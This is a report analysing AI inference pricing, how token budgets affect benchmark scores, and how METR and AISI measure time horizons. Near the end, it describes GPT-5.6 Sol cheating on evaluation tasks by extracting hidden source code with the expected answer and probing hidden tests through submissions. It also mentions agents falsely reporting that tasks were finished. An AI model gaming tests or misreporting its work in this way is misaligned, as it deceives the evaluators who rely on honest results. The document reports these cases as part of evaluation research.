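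The price of a score can also fall faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure, because developers can train for well-known tests. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy and say their numbers should not be read as exact. Luna, the cheap model in their example, came close to Claude Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond but did far worse in computer security.

Zhu recalculated the results without benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. This barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But it moved the price index by 0.49 log points per year, a factor of about 1.6, compared with a total fall of 0.73 log points per year. A price index depends on how far apart models are in quality as well as on their order. If a new model costs the same as an old one, it counts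 as a large price cut if it is much better and a small one if it is only slightly better, though the ranking is the same in both cases.

Prices can also fall because companies accept losses. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr expected the price curve to be much flatter with AI companies' operating losses added back. Nobody has published that calculation for these benchmarks. If subsidies explain part of the fall, prices could fall more slowly or even rise when investors want profits.

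A more basic problem is that a model with a lower listed price can cost more to run. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, compared the listed prices of eight reasoning models with what they actually cost to run. It defined the listed price as the sum of the charges for a million input and a million output tokens. The first version, from March 2026, compared all 28 pairs of models on nine sets of tasks, and the model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%). The revised version, from May 2026, uses twelve sets of tasks, including work by agents, and puts the share at 32%.

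Hidden reasoning caused most of the reversals. On one contest problem in the March version, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the same correct answer in about the same number of visible tokens. But GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, which made Gemini about 2.5 times as expensive despite its lower price per token. When Chen and colleagues left out the cost of reasoning, 70% of the reversals disappeared. Even when the same model answered the same question, the amount of reasoning varied by up to 9.7 times between runs, so a buyer can't know the cost of a single answer in advance.

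Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a lower price per token than closed models, but they can use enough extra tokens to cancel out the saving. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that they used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions.

The reversals do not show which model is better value. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. A model that cost more may also have answered more questions correctly, or might have scored just as well with less reasoning. The largest reversal, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, seems to compare a model that reasoned at length with one that did not. The March version gives an example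 of a reversal among models that all reasoned, by a factor of 6.2.

Still, the study shows how far list prices can mislead a forecaster. GPT-5.2's list price was 4.5 times Gemini 3 Flash's, and at Roodman's rate a price would take about seven months to fall that much. But running all nine sets of tasks cost more with Gemini 3 Flash ($643) than with GPT-5.2 ($527).

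## How much do benchmark scores rise when models may spend more?

A model's benchmark score depends on how many tokens the evaluator lets it use, though price studies mostly treat the score as fixed. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measured this effect by giving six models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Compared with budgets typical of published tests, these larger budgets raised scores by about 12 percentage points on two benchmarks and by at most slightly over one point on three others.

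### How the study worked

The models were three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). On three of the benchmarks, they had tools and a computer to work on. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro requires repairs to real software, and FrontierMath requires a program that returns the answer to a mathematics problem. The other two benchmarks consist only of questions. Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many academic fields, and HealthBench scores replies to medical conversations against checklists that doctors wrote.

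Every model used the same simple scaffold. When the text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, so that the model could keep working past the limit on how much it can read at once. The budget counted both the tokens the model read and the tokens it wrote. An agent normally rereads its earlier work at every step, so it can use a million tokens while writing far fewer.

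Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, the software confirmed receipt of each answer without revealing whether it was right. In the other, it reported whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the attempt after a fully correct one. An attempt also ended if the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks five times in each condition, for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts.

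McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success once the model submitted a right answer, even if it later changed that answer, so a score curve can never fall.

They also drew on two earlier AISI security tests, in which the software told the model when it had succeeded. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Ten models tried these with 50 million tokens per attempt. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Five models tried it with up to 100 million tokens.

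### Gains over typical budgets

The typical token budget is hard to establish because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit. TerminalBench limits time and SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of steps, so the researchers counted the tokens their own attempts had used by the point where those limits would have applied. This gave a range for each benchmark, and they measured how much scores rose as the token budget increased beyond the top of that range.

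| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
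| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ± figures show the spread between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is almost as large as the average gain, so some models probably gained very little and others 20 points or more. The FrontierMath result is also based on only 12 public problems, which may have been in newer models' training data. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems.

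The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets. TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because 10 million tokens is only 37% more than 7.3 million. If scores kept rising at the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, though this extrapolates far beyond a short stretch of the curve. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a 625-fold increase barely raised scores, and every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Extra tokens may not have helped because the models either had the relevant medical knowledge or lacked it, although McFadyen and colleagues could not rule out that the scaffold or the marking hid an improvement.

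A curve can level off because attempts end before the model has used its full token budget. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts ran out of tokens. A different scaffold might raise scores by using the leftover budget, so the gains in the table are best read as a minimum.

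### Why AISI's blog reports larger gains in coding

AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the research for a wider audience. It reports an improvement of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. That figure is hard to reconcile with gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

Most of the difference comes from the starting point. The blog started at one million tokens, near the bottom of the typical range on both benchmarks, while McFadyen and colleagues started at the top. On SWE-Bench Pro the two comparisons don't overlap, because the blog's comparison ends at 10 million tokens and the paper's begins at 16 million. The blog's starting point is closer to what most TerminalBench tasks allow, because the benchmark's median time limit is 15 minutes and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to its longest limit, 3.3 hours.

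The blog's figures also appear to be relative increases, not percentage points. It reports an increase of about 22% for mathematics and academic tasks, but over the same range FrontierMath rose by only 11.7 points and Humanity's Last Exam by only 11.9, from a much lower start. The models averaged about 66% on the two software benchmarks at large budgets. A 25% relative increase ending at 66% is a gain of about 13 points, which is still far more than the paper's figures and makes coding look about as sensitive to the budget as mathematics.

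### Security tasks

Models solve more of the security challenges when given very large token budgets. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project between AISI and the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size took twice as many tokens as the last. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues describe the same pattern across recent agent evaluations in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*.

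These attempts were cheaper than their token counts suggest. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. OpenAI's o3-preview used 57 million tokens on a single ARC puzzle, at an estimated cost of $4,560. AISI's count includes everything the agent reread, for which developers usually charge much less than for new text, and many attempts will have ended well before the limit. A reader therefore can't compare two token budgets without knowing which tokens each one includes.

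AISI and Irregular also calculated how the cost per success changes with the budget. On difficult challenges it is high at small budgets, because most attempts stop before making any real progress. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. A sensible customer would stop near the budget where the cost per success is lowest. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do at all has to keep going, and so will often report abilities that cost more than that customer would pay.

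### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues measured reach, reliability and efficiency separately. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. On tasks within reach, they measured reliability as the share of attempts that succeeded and efficiency as the number of output tokens the model needed for a solution.

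They then estimated how each changed with a model's release date. The table shows the difference these estimates imply between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | −32%* |
| Security challenges | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
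| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | +7%* |
| HealthBench | +10 points | +1 point* | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, while token use fell significantly on four. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models gain mainly in reach and reliability. This is clearly right for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but on the security challenges the newest model also needed only a quarter of the tokens.

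The efficiency figures might understate the newer models' efficiency, because these models also solve harder tasks that take more tokens. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation using only tasks that every model could solve. The saving fell from 75% to 60% on security challenges and rose from 33% to 39% on TerminalBench. All six models could solve only four FrontierMath problems, too few for an estimate.

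Running an old, cheap model for longer therefore does not replace a model that can reach higher scores. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off at smaller budgets than most of their successors. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one, so spending more on Sonnet 4.5 within the tested range would not have raised its score to Mythos Preview's.

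Small models show the same limit. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested models small enough to run on a customer's own hardware, using tasks such as operating a desktop program from screenshots. When they raised the maximum number of steps from 15 to 100, most models hardly improved, although costs kept rising. Fewer attempts stalled at the step limit, but more ended with the agent wrongly reporting that it had finished.

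Extra tokens can fail to help when an agent keeps working on an approach that cannot succeed. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied agents whose task was to train a small language model. The agents changed their overall strategy between one training run and the next only 2.1% of the time. In the hardest setting, when agents used about 14 million extra tokens, the trained model solved one more contest problem, which could have been chance. When a human told the agent once, partway through, to change strategy, the result was up to 17 points higher than when the agent continued on its own with the same remaining budget. The agents had the skill to carry out the better strategy but did not decide to switch to it themselves.

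McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models also began to solve tasks at smaller budgets on every benchmark, so an ability that needs a huge budget today may need a modest one in a later model. But Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is hard to predict from older models' results which additional tasks a newer model can solve. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. A later model with a higher average score may therefore fail at the task that made an earlier demonstration impressive.

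### Feedback and repeated answers

Letting a model answer more than once improved results on all five main benchmarks, but the size of the gain depended on whether the model learned that an answer was wrong. The table's middle columns show how many points later answers added to the first answer's score. The last two columns compare ways of spending the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Later answers, no feedback | Later answers, feedback | One long attempt | Best of ten short attempts |
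|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first answers were right about 24% of the time. Further answers raised the score to about 33% without feedback and to nearly 50% with it. Models needed 12 or 13 answers for most of this gain, and many of the answers were short, so part of the improvement came from ruling out wrong guesses. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, on which a model could have found the answer by guessing.

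Feedback also had a statistically significant, though smaller, effect on SWE-Bench Pro. It sped up improvement on TerminalBench, where models reached 90% of their gain by the fifth answer with feedback and by the fourteenth without it. Being told the official result may have added less on programming and command-line tasks because a model can already learn about some of its mistakes by running its work and reading the error messages.

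### One long attempt or several short ones

To compare serial and parallel use of tokens, the researchers gave both the same total budget and split it equally among the parallel attempts. On TerminalBench, for example, they compared one attempt of 10 million tokens with ten attempts of 1 million each, and counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. Ten short attempts did better on average than one long attempt on all five benchmarks, but by only three to six points on the three that gave the model tools.

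On those benchmarks, splitting the budget also helped only when the total was large. Ten attempts overtook one only at a total of about 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. Jorgensen and colleagues' explanation is that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task varies relatively little between attempts. If a repair usually takes 3 to 6 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million each will nearly always fail, and a hundred would do little better.

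Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget into several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator could therefore underestimate a new model by giving it many short attempts, which might have suited an older model.

The large parallel gain on HealthBench is somewhat suspect because an AI judge marks the answers. When McFadyen and colleagues compared the judge with two stronger models, it scored 17% of submissions at least 0.2 too high, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a pass. It scored about as many too low, and the researchers argue that these errors cancel out. They do in an average, but not in the best of ten attempts. If the errors were independent, ten attempts would include at least one such overestimate 84% of the time. The errors tended to cluster on the same questions, which reduces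 the problem. The same check on Humanity's Last Exam found only one wrong answer marked as right among 2,186, so its parallel gain is much more secure.

### Would a user see these gains?

McFadyen and colleagues argue that a test with a small budget can understate a model's ability. But their method may overstate it, because they counted any correct answer, even one the model later abandoned, and users seldom have a perfect checker.

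The study's own results somewhat weaken the complaint about checkers. The larger budget added 11.4 points on FrontierMath without feedback, compared with 11.9 with it, and the small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were almost the same in both conditions. Humanity's Last Exam was the exception, with a gain of 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it.

But even in the condition without feedback, the researchers used the answer key afterwards to credit an attempt if any of its answers was correct. A user would have only the list of answers. To measure the effect, McFadyen and colleagues rescored these attempts by their first or last answer alone. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then a worse one. The patterns in serial and parallel spending stayed the same. The researchers report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, but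 this can only be true of the last answer, since later answers added 12.7 points to the first answer's score. A programmer who took the model's final version would therefore have got the full benefit of its revisions.

The paper does not give the rescored gains, but its other figures imply a minimum for FrontierMath. Without feedback, 11.4% of attempts first succeeded after using a million tokens, and 5.3% succeeded only on a second or later answer. So in at least 6.1% of attempts, the model's first answer was right and came after the first million tokens. At least about half of the FrontierMath gain would therefore remain under the strictest rule. The same calculation gives no minimum above zero for Humanity's Last Exam, where later answers added 9.3 points and the larger budget added only 8.3. That whole gain could have come from later answers that a user could not have told apart from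 wrong ones.

Other research finds less benefit from extra spending when the agent has to commit to an answer. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) made agents keep working until they had accumulated a set amount of text, even if they tried to stop sooner. Performance usually improved at first, then levelled off or fell, partly because agents lost correct answers they had found earlier. When agents made four attempts instead of one, the chance that at least one was right rose by about half, but they often failed to pick the right one. GPT-5 was generally worse at choosing among the attempts than the models that had made them.

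These results conflict with AISI's less than they seem to. Scores can fall in Li and colleagues' test because a model gets no credit for an answer it later abandons, while under McFadyen and colleagues' scoring rule they cannot fall. Li and colleagues also used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and forced them to continue, which a product doesn't have to do.

Agents can also improve their solutions by checking their own work, although they check it badly. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, followed ten agents on a newer version of TerminalBench after each had reached a complete solution. The agents almost always checked it, but they detected only 61% of wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected. When an agent's check found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time. Nobody told the agents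 whether they were right, yet accuracy rose by 25 points on average between the first complete solution and the final one, a gain that would have been missed if the budget had run out at the first.

A separate AI checker can recover some of the rest. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model compare pairs of attempts at TerminalBench tasks, and it picked the successful one about 78% of the time. A perfect checker choosing from all the entries on the benchmark's leaderboard would score 98.9%. Their checker reached 86.5%, though it may have chosen from a smaller pool of attempts.

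The sceptic's objections therefore matter more for some kinds of work than for others. A patient who asks a medical question cannot tell which of ten answers is best, so the first or last answer is the fairer measure. A company with thorough software tests can use much of what the model finds. In computer security the objections hardly apply, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked and needs it to work only once.

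## How does the token budget change a measured time horizon?

A tight token budget mostly cuts short the attempts at long tasks. An agent might fix a one-line bug with a few thousand tokens but need tens of millions to build a whole program. If every attempt has the same limit, the agent can finish the short tasks but runs out of tokens on the longest ones. The evaluator records those as failures, so the measured time horizon understates what the agent can do.

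### How the tokens needed grow with human time

To measure this link, AISI used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag security challenges. For each task, it took the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, whichever model made it, and compared that number with the time a skilled human needs. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = c · t^a

Here t is the human time in hours, c is the number of tokens a one-hour task needs, and the exponent a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human twice as long needs twice as many tokens if a is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if a is 0.7.

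The pattern holds even for the successes that used the fewest tokens, so AISI thinks the tasks themselves require a minimum number of tokens and that wasteful agents don't fully explain it. A typical attempt uses more than the minimum, so a budget starts to cause failures before it falls to that level. The true exponent might also be higher than the fitted one, because the data exclude successes that would have needed more tokens than the budget allowed, and most of those would be on long tasks.

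Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that fits within a budget B:

longest task = (B / c)^(1/a)

As an illustration, suppose a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens:

| Token budget | Longest task if a = 1 | Longest task if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.25 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 8 million | 4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 32 million | 16 hours | 52 hours |
| 50 million | 25 hours | 99 hours |

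With an exponent of 1, a model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens cannot complete tasks longer than about 1.25 hours, however skilled it is. A budget of 50 million tokens raises that limit to 25 hours. Real limits are less sharp because tasks of the same length need different numbers of tokens.

The 2 million figure is invented, but one of AISI's results suggests that it is about the right size. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. For a 20-hour task, the illustration gives 40 million tokens if a is 1 and 16 million if a is 0.7.

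AISI also gives a rule of thumb that doesn't fit its own exponent. It says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work, which is roughly a million-fold rise from a minute to a week. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0 implies a rise of only about 230 to 2,400 times. The exponent is safer to use because AISI fitted it to individual tasks.

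### Horizons on security tasks

AISI then calculated 80% time horizons for its security challenges at different token budgets. If an attempt found the answer after 6 million tokens, AISI counted it as a failure at a budget of 2.5 million and a success at 50 million. It fitted a logistic curve to the results at each budget, much as METR does.

One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. AISI also fitted a trend line through the best models over time, and the horizon at the most recent end of that line rose from about 2 hours to 14.

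With 20 times the budget, the horizons grew sixfold and sevenfold. If tokens had been the only limit, the horizons would have grown at least 20-fold under the power law, so the models' skill must also have limited them. On average, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by 50% to 60%.

A larger token budget also made progress look faster. AISI had previously estimated, using a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, that horizons on these challenges had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the most recent year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Making the earlier trend 60% steeper would give a doubling time of 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods.

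A larger token budget makes the trend steeper because a small budget limits strong models more than weak ones. Suppose a model has the skill for half-hour tasks, and its successor a year later has the skill for four-hour tasks. With a large budget, the measured time horizon rises eightfold, which is a doubling every four months. If a small budget prevents the same two models from completing tasks longer than 1.25 hours, the measured horizon rises from 0.5 to at most 1.25 hours, which is a doubling every nine months at best.

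AISI's method could exaggerate the effect somewhat, because an agent given 50 million tokens may start more slowly than one limited to 2.5 million.

### METR's token curves

METR has found much smaller effects on its software tasks. It uses a similar method to check whether a budget was large enough. It gives every attempt by an agent the same budget, then recalculates the horizon at lower token counts by counting any attempt still unfinished at that point as a failure. If the horizon has levelled off by the end of the budget, a larger budget would probably add little.

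Last-minute submissions can distort the curve of successes against tokens used. When an agent has nearly used up its tokens, it gets a reminder to submit its solution, and some models only then hand in work they had already done. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 attempts, each with a budget of 8 million tokens. By 5 million tokens, 40 have succeeded, and by 7.5 million, 42 have. Ten more succeed after the reminder, so the total jumps to 52 at the end of the budget.

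If those ten agents already had working solutions at 5 million tokens, an actual budget of 5 million would have triggered the reminder earlier and produced about 50 successes. The extra 3 million tokens would have added two successes, not the twelve shown on the curve. But the agents may instead have been short of tokens and rushed to submit unfinished work, some of which happened to pass. In that case, a larger budget might help a lot. The curve looks the same either way, so the evaluator has to rerun the test with more tokens to find out which happened.

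METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with two token budgets in Claude Code, the company's own coding scaffold. According to METR's comparison of scaffolds, performance did not clearly level off in the first test, which had a budget of 8 million tokens. METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and in preliminary results the 50% horizon barely changed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had a budget of 32 million tokens, the highest METR had used as of November 2025, according to its report on the model. The budget was large partly because OpenAI's interface could not return several candidate replies to a single request, so the scaffold used more tokens for each action. The model generally used its tokens productively, but the gain beyond 5 million was modest. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes.

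### Why the two sets of results differ

If the rate AISI found on security tasks held for Opus 4.5, quadrupling the budget should have made its horizon about 2.3 times as long, from about five hours to more than eleven. METR's estimates are imprecise, but it would probably have noticed such a change, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both measurements in the same way.

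Part of the difference may be that AISI started from a smaller budget. Its comparison begins at 2.5 million tokens, and METR's curve supports this explanation because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained most of its horizon within the first 5 million. But the smaller starting budget can't explain the whole difference unless AISI's gains were concentrated at the low end. At AISI's average rate, the horizon would rise only 1.5-fold between 2.5 and 5 million tokens, and fourfold between 5 and 50 million. Token counts from different tests are also hard to compare. METR warns that differences in scaffolds and interfaces can make comparisons misleading even between models in its own tests.

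METR's two models were also older than the newest ones in AISI's study. AISI tested the effect of model generation on security tasks and found that newer models gained more from a larger budget. By a rough estimate from its figures, the gain from the larger budget grew from about 2.4-fold to 7-fold over the year in question, assuming that horizons at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months and that the trend at 50 million was 60% steeper. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in November 2025, more than halfway through that year. For a model of that date, quadrupling the budget should still roughly double the horizon. The models' age therefore explains only a little of the gap, and the idea that newer models would gain more on METR's tasks is a conjecture.

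The type of task probably matters more. In AISI's security tests, the software notified the model when it had succeeded, so a model that had not yet found the answer had a clear reason to keep trying. On METR's tasks, an agent usually has to decide when its work is good enough to submit, and it can't use the rest of its budget afterwards. In one of METR's tests, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. In another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, and extra tokens would not have restored them.

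AISI's benchmark results also fit this explanation, since gains were larger where agents could check their work. But it has not yet been tested for time horizons. A direct test would run the same model on the same tasks at several token budgets, with and without telling the model whether it had succeeded.

AISI reports horizons at 80% reliability, while METR's token curves show them at 50%. If a budget simply cuts off long tasks first, it should affect METR's results more, because the 50% horizon is longer. In the illustration, a budget of 8 million tokens allows tasks of 4 to 7 hours. That limit could hold down a five-hour horizon, but not the 27 minutes that METR reported as Opus 4.5's 80% horizon. The opposite could happen if extra tokens mainly let a model finish slow attempts at tasks it usually solves, because that would raise the 80% horizon most. This is also a conjecture, which evaluators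 could check by publishing both horizons at each budget.

### Do METR's scaffolds hold models back?

If METR's scaffolds were poor at using long budgets, its flat curves would be weak evidence about the models. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the real improvement in coding agents during 2025 came from Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. It criticises METR for not testing them, but METR has tested both.

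METR's usual scaffolds are ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Triframe uses several copies of the model at each step. One gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The agent then takes the highest-rated action. METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe.

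METR repeatedly resampled its data to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, very close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

METR had also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex and got a 50% horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold. A simple scaffold that automatically condensed earlier work also did worse than METR's usual one. These comparisons were less exact because the tasks differed slightly, and METR had spent much less time refining the simple scaffold.

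Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, which may explain why they did no better on tasks without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, though no user was there to answer. METR acknowledges that telling agents not to give up early could moderately improve results. It tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex, but doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon.

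These tests make it unlikely that METR would have found much longer horizons by switching to a popular coding tool. They don't rule out a scaffold that makes better use of very large budgets, since the only direct test of a larger budget used Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

### Why METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable

To estimate a 50% horizon well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including some so long that the agent usually fails. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When an agent succeeds at most of those, the fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, where a few results can move the estimate by many hours.

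When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had looked for the limits of its earlier suite. It imagined a composite agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done. Even this composite had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed seven tasks that seemed faulty. No real agent of the time would have come close to that, because the composite benefited from whichever agent had been luckiest on each task.

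Models approached the limit sooner than expected. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours.

In its 8 May 2026 update, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview's estimate was near or above that limit. The safest reading is a horizon of roughly 16 hours or more, with no dependable upper figure.

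Choices in the analysis also matter more near this limit. METR (2026) describes correcting a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models' horizons.

Changing the tasks also affected the trend. When METR (2026) introduced the January suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, making the trend about 26% steeper. That is less than half the change AISI got by raising the token budget on security tasks. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of most older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%.

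### METR's measurements since May 2026

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite in June 2026 and could not settle on a single figure. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in ReAct. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
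|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the confidence interval in the second row is so wide. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. METR believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and this counts against the highest figure.

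How METR scored cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon at least 24-fold, far more than the token budget changed horizons in AISI's tests. Seven months earlier, counting cheating as success had lengthened GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. The scoring matters more now because it affects some of the few long tasks that determine a strong model's horizon.

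In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Tests like these can give evidence about long, difficult work without converting it into human hours.

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November let METR measure beyond the old limit. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If METR's estimates for the long tasks were all double the true times, a horizon in that range would also be about double its true value.

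Longer tasks also need larger budgets. In the illustration, a 40-hour task needs 26 million tokens if the exponent is 0.7 and 80 million if it is 1. A budget of 32 million tokens might therefore be enough or far too small, depending on the exponent. Comparing a week-long horizon with an older one thus requires knowing both budgets.

### From no reasoning to a billion tokens

At the lowest extreme, a model gets no tokens for reasoning and has to answer at once. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It also says that a reliable figure would require longer tasks. A 40-hour work week is 60 to 160 times as long as the probable range. This comparison is very rough because the tasks were different,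 but it suggests that a strong model can do little long work without room to reason and act.

The largest token budgets are in Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens there, about 31 times METR's budget of 32 million. It made progress on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks, which earlier models could not do.

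If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens and the exponent is 1, a billion tokens would cover a 500-hour task, or about twelve work weeks, which roughly matches AISI's description. With an exponent of 0.7, a billion tokens would cover more than three years of work, so either the lower exponent does not hold for tasks this long or the model used far more tokens than it needed.

MirrorCode shows that a model can still make useful progress at budgets far beyond those in most tests. It doesn't show how much of that progress came from the budget, because the model was also newer than the ones it beat. Running the same model with 50 million tokens would help separate the two effects. The task may also suit long attempts unusually well, since an existing program defines precisely what the new one should do, whereas an engineer designing a new product has no finished version to copy.

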